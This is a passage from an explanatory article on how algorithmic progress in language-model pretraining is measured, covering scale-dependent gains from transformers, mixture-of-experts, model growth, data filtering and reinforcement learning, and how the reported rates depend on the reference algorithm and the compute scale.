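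An LSTM that followed the same recipe up to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP would have about 7 billion parameters in one layer, roughly 360 times as many as the largest LSTM in the experiments. One layer may not be the best design at that size, and a deeper LSTM that scaled better would shrink the extrapolated gain.

Training settings also matter. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, was standard for LSTMs because developers trained them on small collections of text. Gundlach and colleagues found that removing it cut the loss of a 3.3-million-parameter LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. On a curve with an exponent of 0.07, that improvement is equivalent to using about 7 times as much compute, nearly as much as the whole measured gap between the LSTM and the transformer at small scale. They removed dropout at every size, so this setting doesn't bias the comparison. An untried setting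 could still matter, particularly if its benefit grew with size.

Gundlach and colleagues say they can't rule this out. They found very little published work on how LSTMs scale, and note that researchers took years to find good scaling rules for transformers. Kaplan's recipe is an example of the risk, since it was also extrapolated from models that were too small. Correcting its error is now one of the two gains in the decomposition.

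Jasha Droppo and Oguz Elibol also found a steeper slope for transformers in 2021, in models of speech sounds. The new experiments could understate the transformer's advantage because the models trained on sequences of only 128 tokens. Ho and colleagues suggest that transformers may have a larger advantage over recurrent networks when the text is longer than about 1,000 tokens.

### What the older data say about exponents

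If the transformer changed the slope of the scaling law, the change might also appear in the results of the 230 published models that Ho and colleagues collected. Most of the models with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, a range that Gundlach and colleagues could reach only by extrapolation, so the results are more relevant in this respect.

Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of their fit, and some let the exponents vary. They judged each version by how well it predicted the loss of models that they had left out of the fit:

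| How the fit lets algorithms improve | Lowest prediction error |
|---|---|
| No improvement over time | 0.063 |
| Only through exponents that drift over time | 0.063 |
| Steady yearly gains, with fixed exponents | 0.049 |
| Steady yearly gains plus drifting exponents | 0.049 |
| Steady yearly gains plus separate exponents for transformers | 0.050 |

Allowing the exponents to change did not improve the predictions. In the version that included both kinds of progress, steady gains accounted for nearly all of the progress, and Ho and colleagues concluded that progress through exponents was negligible.

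This conflicts with the scaling experiments, but it is a weak test, because training compute grew about 4.1-fold a year over the same period. Suppose the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows as the 0.33 power of compute. Then the advantage of the newest models rises by about 60% a year even if nobody invents anything. In a fit that allows steady yearly gains, this growth will appear as progress over time, and a different exponent will not be needed. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that date and scale are hard to separate because they are correlated. A drifting exponent is also a poor description of the switch from LSTMs to transformers, which happened once, in about 2017. The last row of the table matches the hypothesis most closely. Its slightly higher error is only weak evidence against the scaling result, since the data are noisy and include few large LSTMs.

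Ho and colleagues found much faster progress after the start of 2017 than before, though they found no such clear difference when they divided the data at other years. A jump at that point is consistent with the arrival of the transformer followed by rapid growth in compute. However, Parker Whitfill has argued that the original estimate is biased because it assumes that all laboratories had equally good methods at the same time. If the laboratories with more compute also had better methods, the fit can attribute gains from one to the other, and the true rate of progress could be as much as nine times slower. The 22,000 might then be too high, and the gap that scale dependence has to explain would be smaller.

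### Gains that the experiments leave out

The decomposition covers changes to the model and to how developers split their budget. It leaves out all training after the pretraining stage, and Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data, though they note that data may influence the exponents themselves. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* raises a related doubt about the first version's close match with the 22,000. Techniques that let models read longer passages must account for some of the measured progress, so a decomposition that omits them should fall short of that figure. Ho and colleagues roughly estimate that longer passages could have lowered loss each year by 10 to 60% as much as algorithmic progress did. The current total does fall short by a factor of 6.5, which those techniques and better data could help explain.

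Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 estimate, assessed the first version in a newsletter for Epoch AI. He gives scale dependence considerable weight, partly because earlier evidence suggested that some designs scale better than others, and he accepts that his own method assumed no such dependence. But he says the argument is not a "slam-dunk", because it rests on one paper and its lines extend about five orders of magnitude past the data. The size of the effect could change with scale, so an experiment at 10¹⁷ FLOP may be a poor guide to training at 10²³. He also notes that the paper's 2.23-fold yearly gain is well below his own best guess of about 10-fold, which covers all stages of training and has a range of 2 to 50. The current total of 3,360 would lower the yearly figure to about 2.1.

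Ho also objects that capabilities kept improving in a year when training compute grew little. Gains that come from using old inventions at larger scale should slow when compute stops growing, so he thinks better data more easily explains that year's improvement.

Cunningham and colleagues are less cautious and say the evidence is conclusive that past progress favoured large scale. They add that researchers may have found such methods because developers were increasing compute and wanted methods that would use it well. In that case, the 88% reflects what researchers were looking for between 2012 and 2023 as well as which methods were available to find.

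## Which machine learning improvements grow, stay level or shrink as compute increases?

Gundlach and colleagues counted mixture-of-experts as a twofold gain at every scale, the largest of the improvements they treated as constant. Researchers who measured it at several scales found a larger gain that rises with compute. The gain from model growth, a newer technique that adds layers partway through training, also rises. The gains from optimizers and most small component changes look roughly level, and filtering the training data seems to help less as compute increases.

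### Mixture-of-experts

A transformer alternates between attention layers, where tokens exchange information, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and hold most of the parameters. A mixture-of-experts model replaces each feed-forward layer with many versions of it, called experts, and a small router sends each token to one or a few of them. With 64 experts per layer, the model has about 43 times as many parameters as it uses on any one token, whereas a dense model uses all its parameters on every token.

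Evidence from 2022 suggested that the benefit of routing would shrink as models grew. For *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, Clark, de las Casas and colleagues trained 168 models with up to 512 experts and three kinds of router. Routing lowered the loss at every size, but by less on larger models. Their fitted law implies that using ten times as many experts lowers the loss by about 10% when each token uses 15 million parameters, and by about 6% when each token uses 1.3 billion. If the trend continued, the benefit would vanish at 937 billion parameters per token for the best router, and at 85 billion and 83 billion for the other two.

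Clark and colleagues trained every model on 130 billion tokens, whatever its size. They warned that the cutoffs depend heavily on the amount of training text and would probably rise with more of it. A 937-billion-parameter model trained this way would get 0.14 tokens per parameter, a tenth of PaLM's ratio.

The amount of text varies with the compute budget in two later papers, *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues, 2024) and *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues at the Chinese company Ant Group, 2025).

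| | Clark and colleagues | Krajewski and colleagues | Tian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models trained | 168 | over 100 | over 300 |
| Largest model, all experts counted | 200 billion parameters | 3.7 billion | 28 billion |
| Training text | 130 billion tokens for all | 16 to 130 billion tokens | rises with the budget |
| Gain over a dense model | fades with size | 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP, over 40 above 10²⁵ | about 7 at 10²² FLOP |

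The 2022 result probably arose because the amount of training text was fixed. Tian and colleagues found that the best mixture-of-experts model for a given compute budget is smaller than the best dense model and trains on more text. At 10²² FLOP, their fits give about 320 billion tokens for the mixture-of-experts model and 180 billion for the dense one. If both get the same text, the mixture-of-experts model is under-trained. Krajewski and colleagues similarly argue that mixture-of-experts models start slowly and overtake dense ones with longer training. Their coefficients give this little support, since the part of the fitted loss that depends on text is already smaller for mixture-of-experts models above roughly 1,300 tokens. Training curves from Ant Group are better evidence, as they show the dense model learning faster at first and the mixture-of-experts model catching up by the end.

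Those curves come from a test of the predicted sevenfold gain. Tian and colleagues trained a mixture-of-experts model that uses 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters on each token, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters, on the same trillion tokens. Their final losses were within about 0.01 of each other. The mixture-of-experts model averaged 45.5 on a large set of benchmarks and the dense model 44.0, though the dense model scored much higher on one set of hard reasoning tasks (48.0 against 35.7).

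The two later studies still disagree about the size of the gain. The formula from Tian and colleagues reproduces their figure of 7 if the logarithm of compute is in base 10. It then gives a gain of about 4.5 at 10²⁰ FLOP, where Krajewski and colleagues estimate 20. Part of the difference is that Krajewski and colleagues activated one expert in 64 and Tian and colleagues about one in 32, but by the same formula, activating one in 64 would raise the gain only to about 5.5. Tuning may matter more. Tian and colleagues adjusted the learning rate and batch size to each budget, while Krajewski and colleagues used the same settings throughout, which could have held back the dense models. The figure of 40 from Krajewski and colleagues is also a long extrapolation, because their largest models used about 86 million parameters per token and so no run used more than about 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

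Forethought argues from these two studies that Gundlach and colleagues understated the role of scale. If the gains still multiply, replacing their factor of 2 with 7 would raise their total gain at 2023 levels of compute from 3,360 to about 12,000, more than half of the 22,000 they were trying to explain. A factor of 20 would raise the total to about 34,000, which is well above 22,000.

### Growing the model during training

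Researchers have generally assumed that changes to a transformer's design alter the constants in its scaling law but not the exponents. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, report several exceptions. They divide a transformer into an opening block, a core and a closing block. A model can run the core more than once, either with the same parameters each time (looping, or recursion) or with separate parameters for each pass. In model growth, training starts with few passes and adds more partway through. The reasoning is that extra depth helps more late in training, because networks learn simple patterns before complex ones.

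Chen and colleagues fitted a separate scaling recipe for each design, so that settings chosen for one would not put another at a disadvantage. At 10²⁰ FLOP, a standard transformer needed 1.55 times as much compute to match the version that grows with separate parameters, and 1.36 times as much to match the version that grows by looping. Part of the gain came from a "boundary operator", a simpler change that rescales the signal between blocks and adds back the output of the first block. This change alone gave a factor of 1.25, so growth with separate parameters added only a further factor of about 1.24. Looping a fixed number of times throughout training did not improve the exponent.

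They then trained a 7.4-billion-parameter model with 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, eight times the largest compute in the fit, and its loss matched the predicted curve. The advantage was 1.8 at that budget, and they project 2.7 at 10²⁵ FLOP. The model also matched the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, on a set of benchmarks with about 20 times less compute. Growth accounts for a factor of only 1.8, so most of the saving must come from other improvements since 2020.

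These gains rise much more slowly than the transformer's advantage over the LSTM. The last column below follows from the published figures and fits.

| Improvement | Gain at a stated compute | Growth for each tenfold increase in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer over LSTM (Gundlach and colleagues) | 77 at 2017 levels | about 2.1× |
| Mixture-of-experts (Tian and colleagues) | 7 at 10²² FLOP | about 1.26× |
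| Mixture-of-experts (Krajewski and colleagues) | 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP | about 1.15× |
| Model growth (Chen and colleagues) | 1.55 at 10²⁰ FLOP | 1.11× to 1.15× |

A gain that grows by a factor of 1.15 with each tenfold increase in compute rises by about a third over a hundredfold increase, and ordinary noise in a scaling experiment could hide a trend of that size. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) takes up the theoretical question of when adding experts changes mainly the constants and not the exponents.

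### Changes that look level

Optimizers give the clearest examples of gains that stay level as compute increases. Gundlach and colleagues found a difference in slope between the LSTM and the transformer, but none between two older optimizers. Chen and colleagues cite two studies of Muon, a newer optimizer, that found a gain of about 1.4 across scales over AdamW, the usual choice, once researchers adjust its settings correctly as models grow. However, the gain from the optimizer that Kallusky and colleagues tested rose with scale.

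Other component changes may look level only because researchers report one number for each. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares three new designs for the residual connection, the path that carries each layer's output forward to later layers, and reports gains of 1.58, 1.35 and 1.30 over the standard design. The boundary operator that Chen and colleagues tested also acts on this path, and its gain rose with compute, so a single figure for a residual design could be too low for larger models.

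*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) tries to sort improvements into two groups. Compute-independent improvements help about equally at low and high compute, while compute-dependent ones do little or do harm at low compute and help a great deal at high compute. Based on published results, the paper classes as compute-dependent the transformer, mixture-of-experts, sparse attention (which lets each token look at only some of the earlier ones) and multi-query attention (which shares some calculations to save memory). It classes as compute-independent layer normalization, rotary position embeddings (a kind of positional encoding) and FlashAttention, which rearranges the attention calculation to suit the memory of graphics processors.

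They then trained small versions of GPT-2 for 50,000 steps each and measured the gain as the ratio of steps needed to reach the same loss:

| Improvement | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
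| The last three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that these results support their classification, but the evidence is thin. The two models differ in size by a factor of about 2, and neither trained to convergence, which takes about 600,000 steps for the full-size version. The combined gain from the "independent" improvements nearly halved on the larger model, so by the definition above they look like shrinking gains. The "dependent" improvements never had a gain above 1. Two of the reported gains also conflict with the reported losses. On the larger model, sparse attention reached a loss of 3.418 and multi-query attention reached 3.535, both lower than the baseline's 3.542. Both must have passed the baseline's final loss within the 50,000 steps, so their gains should be at least 1.

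Training loss is also the wrong test for multi-query attention, whose main purpose is to speed up text generation in a finished model. The experiments didn't include the transformer or mixture-of-experts, which account for the largest gains in their list. In an article for Epoch AI, co-author Henry Josephson acknowledged that the classification was based on small tests combined with published results, not on tests at many scales.

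Whether an improvement grows with size can also depend on the unit of measurement. FlashAttention performs the same arithmetic as ordinary attention, so its gain in FLOP stays level at about 1 for both model sizes. Its gain in training time grows, from a speedup of 1.28 on the smaller model (106 minutes cut to 83) to 1.51 on the larger one (484 minutes cut to 320).

### Data filtering

Developers usually train on a small part of the text they could collect. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, held about 240 trillion tokens by the end of 2022, and one widely used filtered version keeps about 1% to 2% of it. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested whether filtering still helps when compute is plentiful. They applied five filters, which kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of the text, to a random sample of 670 million tokens. They then trained models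 of different sizes on each version, with no limit on how often the text was repeated, and measured loss on cleaner collections of web and educational text.

The unfiltered sample gave the worst results at low compute and the best at high compute. The 15-million-parameter model seemed unlikely ever to do better on the unfiltered sample than on any of the four looser filters, but models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better on it than on any of the five filtered versions. In the same experiments, the 330-million-parameter model even improved when Mohri and colleagues added documents with the words in random order, perhaps because the words that appear together still carry information. They suggest that a large model has enough capacity to handle bad text in parts of the network that don't interfere with the rest, while a small one doesn't.

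The more text there is, the more compute it takes for unfiltered text to give better results than filtered text. With a billion-parameter model, this took about one pass through the 670-million-token sample, three passes through 2 billion tokens and ten passes through 10 billion. A sample 15 times larger therefore needed about 150 times as much training. Mohri and colleagues extrapolated to all 240 trillion tokens and put the crossover near 10³⁰ FLOP. Recent large pretraining runs use about 5 × 10²⁶, some 2,000 times less, and the paper cites a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030.

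That extrapolation covers a factor of 24,000 in the amount of text and compares unfiltered text with only one filter. It also assumes ordinary dense models and no synthetic text. The direction of the effect is more certain than the figure of 10³⁰, because filtering leaves less text, and a model that has already trained on the good part many times gains little from training on it again. Filters still work well where fresh text is abundant. For example, *TBDFiltering* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 3 models, trained from scratch on 172 billion tokens, did significantly better on eight tasks when a filter chose the tokens than when they were sampled at random.

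### Data against model recipes

If filtering loses value at scale, the estimated contribution of better data should also depend on scale. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) chose one open model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained combinations of them with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Because the text varied, they compared models on ten fairly easy question-answering benchmarks instead of loss. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data were worth a factor of 12.0 and six years of better model recipes a factor of 3.7, for a combined factor of about 44, or 1.9 per year.

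The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, and a simple sum of their effects explained 88% of the variation in scores. But the multipliers apply to only one budget. Patel and Han also compared the full grid of recipes and text collections at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, but that budget is only about three times smaller, too narrow a range to show whether the factor of 12.0 is rising or falling. They trained at other small scales too, but results from small models can't show whether the factor holds at 10²⁶ FLOP, where the differences in capacity that Mohri and colleagues describe would matter most.

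Patel and Han suspect that data gains shrink as compute increases and that model improvements are worth more than the figure of 3.7. Poor text wastes much of a small model's limited capacity, but a large model has capacity for almost any text, and filtering too hard would make it train on the same text dozens of times. Much of the model research since 2019 has gone into making large training runs possible, because training at that scale can become unstable or run out of memory and bandwidth. A design that prevents these problems may bring little gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP.

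The estimate for data improvements is probably also higher because it was measured with benchmarks instead of loss. Gundlach and colleagues put data improvements at no more than a factor of 3 and judged that estimate too uncertain to include. Mohri and colleagues mention a 2025 study in which a quality filter may have improved benchmark scores without improving loss on high-quality text. Many filters favour educational pages, which resemble the questions in these benchmarks. Data improvements could therefore be worth a factor of 12 for answering such questions but much less for predicting text in general.

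### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

Reinforcement learning now takes up a growing share of training compute, and the best public evidence on how it scales comes from Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) testing design choices, and ran their final recipe for up to 100,000 GPU-hours on a model with 8 billion parameters. Performance followed an S-shaped curve, and a curve fitted to the early part of a run predicted the rest well. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, gives the formula:

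r(C) = r₀ + (A − r₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here r is the average reward, which measures how often the model succeeds. It starts at r₀ and approaches a ceiling A as compute C increases. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how sharply the curve rises.

A pretraining curve also flattens out, but its floor comes mostly from the text, so two methods can share it. In reinforcement learning, the ceiling depends on the method. According to the survey, longer answers and larger batches raise the ceiling but slow early progress. These differences make a compute-equivalent gain hard to state. In a made-up example, both methods start at 0.2 with B = 1. The old method has a ceiling of 0.6 and a C_mid of 1 unit, and the new one has a ceiling of 0.7 and a C_mid of 2 units.

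| Target reward | Old method needs | New method needs | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.55 | 7 | 4.7 | 1.5 |
| 0.59 | 39 | 7.1 | 5.5 |
| 0.60 or more | never reaches it | 8 or more | undefined |

The new method looks a third worse in a short test and too much better to measure in a long one. If Khatri and colleagues are right about the shape of the curve, gains of this kind almost necessarily depend on scale, but no single exponent describes how they grow.

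The starting model also matters. In their experiments, a larger mixture-of-experts model matched and then passed the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. The larger model's extra pretraining compute partly offsets that saving, so the gain depends on how a developer counts the two stages. Forethought adds that reinforcement learning needs the model to succeed at least occasionally, or there is nothing to reward. Below some size the method may hardly work, and small models level off much lower than large ones. These observations suggest that the gain grows with scale. To find a clean function like the one for pretraining, researchers would need to hold the text, the pretraining and the intermediate stages fixed while they varied compute. They would also need the missing measure of performance on unfamiliar tasks.

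### Why small tests mislead

A good method can fail a small test because its gain is too small to detect at that scale. If the growth gain that Chen and colleagues measured between 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOP followed the same trend at smaller scales, the advantage of 1.55 would shrink to about 1.02 at 10¹⁷ FLOP, and a researcher working at that scale would reasonably discard the idea. Extending the formula from Tian and colleagues down to 10¹⁷ FLOP gives a mixture-of-experts gain of about 2.3, close to the flat factor of 2 that Gundlach and colleagues used.

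Using the same settings at every scale can also give misleading results, because the best settings change with compute. Tian and colleagues found that between 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP, the best learning rate for a mixture-of-experts model falls by a factor of about 4 and the best batch size rises by a factor of about 29. A team that uses its small-scale settings in a large run may wrongly conclude that the method has stopped working. Chen and colleagues think this is one reason nobody had noticed that model growth changes the exponent. Earlier studies of growth and looping had not fitted separate settings for each design.

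Methods that do well in small tests can fail in large runs for other reasons. Strict data filtering helps a small model conserve its limited capacity, but a large model has capacity to spare, so it needs the filtering less. Splitting experts into smaller pieces lowers the loss for a given amount of text, but Krajewski and colleagues found in one run that the computation needed for routing outweighed the benefit once the pieces became too small. A method that is unstable in large runs may also appear stable on one processor.

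Testing at several sizes helps but doesn't guarantee the right answer. Clark and colleagues recommended it and tested a wide range of model sizes, but their forecast was wrong because they kept the training text fixed. Chen and colleagues did better by changing the model, training text and settings together, then checking their prediction with a run eight times beyond the fitted range. However, their projection for 10²⁵ FLOP is at 8,000 times the compute of that run, so the check covers only a small part of the extrapolation.

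Researchers may not need very large runs to discover scale-dependent improvements. Sanderson and colleagues estimate a transformer gain of at least 20 from translation results for a model that took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train, less than a hundred-millionth of the compute used in a recent large run. Tom Davidson has argued on similar grounds that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. Josephson replied in the Epoch AI article that "small" experiments at leading companies now use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, far more than an independent researcher can usually afford.

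## Can a rate of algorithmic progress be stated without a reference algorithm and a scale?

Researchers usually report algorithmic progress as a rate, such as a threefold improvement in training efficiency each year. A rate would be enough if every improvement multiplied efficiency by the same factor at every scale, but some gains grow with compute, so the rate depends on which older method researchers compare against and how much compute they assume. Gundlach and colleagues give an example in which the same series of models improves by 63% a year or not at all, depending on the comparison.

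### One series of models, two rates

The series consists of modern mixture-of-experts transformers that all use the same algorithms, each trained with more compute than the last. Gundlach and colleagues assume that compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the historical trend for notable models. Under that assumption, the gain over an LSTM grows about 63% a year, while the gain over a dense transformer stays twofold.

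Both results follow from the slopes of the scaling laws. With an exponent of 0.093, a year's 4.1-fold increase in compute removes about 12% of the transformer's loss above the floor. The LSTM's exponent is about 0.069, so it needs 6.7 times as much compute to make the same improvement. The gain is the ratio of the LSTM's compute to the transformer's, so it grows each year by a factor of 6.7/4.1, or 1.63. A dense transformer has the same exponent as the mixture-of-experts model in this example, so its compute also grows 4.1-fold and the gain over it stays constant. The table starts from the 3,360-fold gain at 2023 compute and extends it at these rates.

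| Year | Compute of the new model (FLOP) | LSTM needs | Gain over LSTM | Dense transformer needs | Gain over dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.3 × 10²² | 4.4 × 10²⁵ | 3,360 | 2.6 × 10²² | 2 |
| 2024 | 5.3 × 10²² | 2.9 × 10²⁶ | 5,500 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 2 |
| 2025 | 2.2 × 10²³ | 2.0 × 10²⁷ | 8,900 | 4.4 × 10²³ | 2 |
| 2026 | 9.0 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 14,600 | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 2 |

Both rates are approximate. The 63% depends on the LSTM's exponent, which is uncertain, and values of 0.065 and 0.075 would give 84% and 40% a year instead. The 0% assumes that mixture-of-experts is worth a factor of 2 at every scale. If its gain rises by a factor of 1.15 to 1.26 with each tenfold increase in compute, as the more detailed studies suggest, the gain over a dense transformer grows by 9% to 15% a year. The argument still holds, because measuring against the recipe that all the models in the series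 use always gives a rate of exactly zero.

Progress measured against an old method can therefore stay fast even when this year's recipe is no better than last year's. Gundlach and colleagues distinguish this from the familiar warning that progress may not continue. In their example, the measured growth continues indefinitely, but developers who already use the recipe benefit only from the larger runs.

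### Fixing one choice leaves the other open

Holding compute fixed stops the growth in the table, but the measured rate still depends on the reference algorithm. Suppose that at a budget of 10¹⁸ FLOP, a year of research lowers the loss above the floor by 5%. A transformer with an exponent of 0.093 would need 1.74 times as much compute to get the same improvement, and an LSTM with an exponent of 0.07 would need 2.08 times as much. The year's progress is therefore 74% measured against the transformer and 108% measured against the LSTM, although the budget and the new models are the same.

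Even with a fixed reference algorithm, the rate of progress depends on the scale at which it is measured. If a developer follows Kaplan's 2020 advice on model size and training text, and compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the gain from correcting that advice grows about 20% a year between 10¹⁹ and 10²¹ FLOP and about 66% a year between 1.3 × 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

Whether algorithms have improved faster than hardware can depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues compare the 22,000-fold estimate of algorithmic progress with a 32-fold gain from Moore's law over ten years. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, they estimate that algorithmic progress may be only about 20-fold, less than the hardware gain.

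A rate of progress doesn't depend on a reference algorithm if it measures how much the compute needed to reach a fixed loss fell between two dates. Any reference method needs the same compute to reach that loss at both dates, so it cancels out. But choosing a loss also means choosing a scale. The transformer's measured gain over the LSTM is 7.9-fold at the easier loss target and 29-fold at the harder one. Spread over 2012 to 2023, these gains come to 21% and 36% a year.

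Forethought used the first version of Gundlach's paper to calculate how much fixing the scale changes the rate. Along the actual trend in compute, efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every 7 months. With compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it rose only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Forethought notes that a different fixed budget would give a different doubling time.

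The transformer accounts for nearly all of that 155-fold gain. If the other improvements contribute a factor of about 2.6, efficiency without the transformer doubled only about every six years. The doubling time also depends on the start date. Gundlach and colleagues count from 2012 because the LSTM was already available then, and the 2.23-fold yearly rate in the first version of their paper corresponds to a doubling every 10 months. If Forethought had counted from 2012, its two doubling times would have been about 11 and 21 months. Their ratio would still be about 2, so the ratio is the more robust result.

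Developers may avoid an outdated reference by comparing each model with the previous year's methods, but Davidson (2026) shows in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that the measured gain still depends on which year's training compute is used. In his hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. The 2025 methods would need 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model, a gain of about 3.3. If the company instead trained a model using the 2026 methods with only 10²⁵ FLOP, the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match it, a gain of 2.5. Davidson guesses that rumours of tenfold yearly gains at AI companies come from the first calculation.

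### What the published rates hold fixed

Epoch AI found published estimates of algorithmic progress in pretraining ranging from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Some of the spread is noise. One common approach fits a line through models that reached the same capability level with less and less compute. With only a few models per line, this approach has occasionally produced rates like 30,000-fold a year. The estimates also differ in what they hold fixed.

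The fastest serious estimate comes from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk. Scher estimated how fast the training compute needed to match an existing model's capability falls. He combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on an index of benchmarks, for models from 2023 to 2025. For each score, he kept only the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to those. On the median line, the compute needed falls 16-fold a year, halving every 2.9 months. In an average weighted by Scher's judgement of which capability levels matter most, it falls about 60-fold a year, halving every 2 months. He expects a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

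A line that starts from a wastefully trained model will fall too fast, and some of Scher's lines start from models such as xAI's Grok. The discussion under the full text of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives three index levels that don't include those models, at which the required compute still fell 17-fold, 26-fold and 17-fold a year. Other biases are harder to remove. Newer models are more likely to have seen the benchmark questions in training, or to have had training aimed at them. They also often reason at length before they answer, which saves training compute but uses more compute per answer.

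| Estimate | What it holds fixed | Period | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Loss on two text collections, with one rate for all scales | 2012–2023 | 2.7 (1.8 to 6.3) |
| Cunningham and colleagues | GPT-2's loss | 2019–2026 | 2.5 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, current version | LSTM as reference, compute rising with the trend | 2012–2023 | 2.1 |
| Forethought, from the first version | LSTM as reference, 10¹⁸ FLOP | 2017–2025 | 1.9 |
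| Patel and Han | 10¹⁹ FLOP, scores on ten benchmarks | 2019–2025 | 1.9 |
| MIRI | Score on a benchmark index, all training stages included | 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 |

Scale dependence can't explain why Scher's figure is so much higher than the others. Matching an old capability level takes less compute every year, so the newest models he compares are relatively small, and gains that grow with compute should help them less. The larger differences are that he measures benchmark scores instead of loss and includes training after pretraining. His rate therefore includes gains from distillation, synthetic text and reinforcement learning, all of which can help a small model match an older large one.

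Epoch AI also compares OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, which used about as much training compute but scores much lower on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Epoch AI infers a gain of 2-fold to 5-fold a year from the relation between compute and MMLU scores in earlier GPT models. That is well below Scher's range, although both estimates use benchmarks.

Parker Whitfill's objection, that laboratories don't all have equally good methods at the same date, applies to the first row of the table. If their methods differ, the fit gives the wrong value for how much compute alone lowers the loss, and therefore the wrong rate of progress. Suppose that compute grows 4.1-fold a year, and that among laboratories at the same date, those with ten times more compute also have methods 1.5 times as efficient. The fit then overestimates the effect of compute, and gives a rate of 1.9 a year when the true rate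 is 2.7. If the laboratories with less compute have the better methods, perhaps because they have to economise, the fit gives a rate of 2.7 when the true rate is 1.8.

The bias can therefore go in either direction, as Epoch AI acknowledges. Anson Ho worries about the second case. If progress were nine times slower, the 8.4-month halving time would become more than six years. Whitfill's argument is about differences between laboratories and Gundlach's is about differences between years, but in both cases compute and the quality of methods rise or fall together, so their effects are hard to separate by fitting published models.

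### OpenAI's loss record

The newest evidence has the same problem in a simpler form. In November 2026, Pachocki published the log-perplexity, or loss, of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the values, with GPT-3.5 at about 0.99, GPT-4 at about 0.91, and the model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76. The typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token therefore rose from about 37% to 47%.

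Cotra, Denain and Tom Cunningham, writing for the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to the record. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Progress before February 2026 was uneven. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone lowered loss by 0.08, more than three years' progress at the slower rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later.

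A break of this kind is surprising under a scaling law. If effective compute (training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods) grows at a steady rate, loss falls each year by a constant share of what remains above the floor, so the yearly drop should shrink. Converting the two slopes into effective compute requires the loss floor on OpenAI's code, which nobody outside the company knows. With an exponent of 0.093, taken from web text, and losses of 0.9 before the break and 0.8 after it, a floor of zero implies that effective compute grew about 1.3-fold a year and then 8-fold. A floor of 0.5 implies 1.8-fold and then about 270-fold. The sevenfold change in the slope of the loss therefore doesn't by itself determine a rate of algorithmic progress.

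Even if the floor were known, the record would give only the product of compute and methods. An 8-fold rise in effective compute could come from a run 8 times larger with the old methods, from better methods at the same size, or from a bit less than a factor of 3 in each. For example, Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 score about the same. By this measure, OpenAI's methods improved tenfold if GPT-5.5 took a tenth of GPT-4.5's pretraining compute, but didn't improve at all if it took the same amount.

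The release date is a poor substitute for compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on post-training with a smaller model. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) asks for the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published in December 2026, also plots loss against time.

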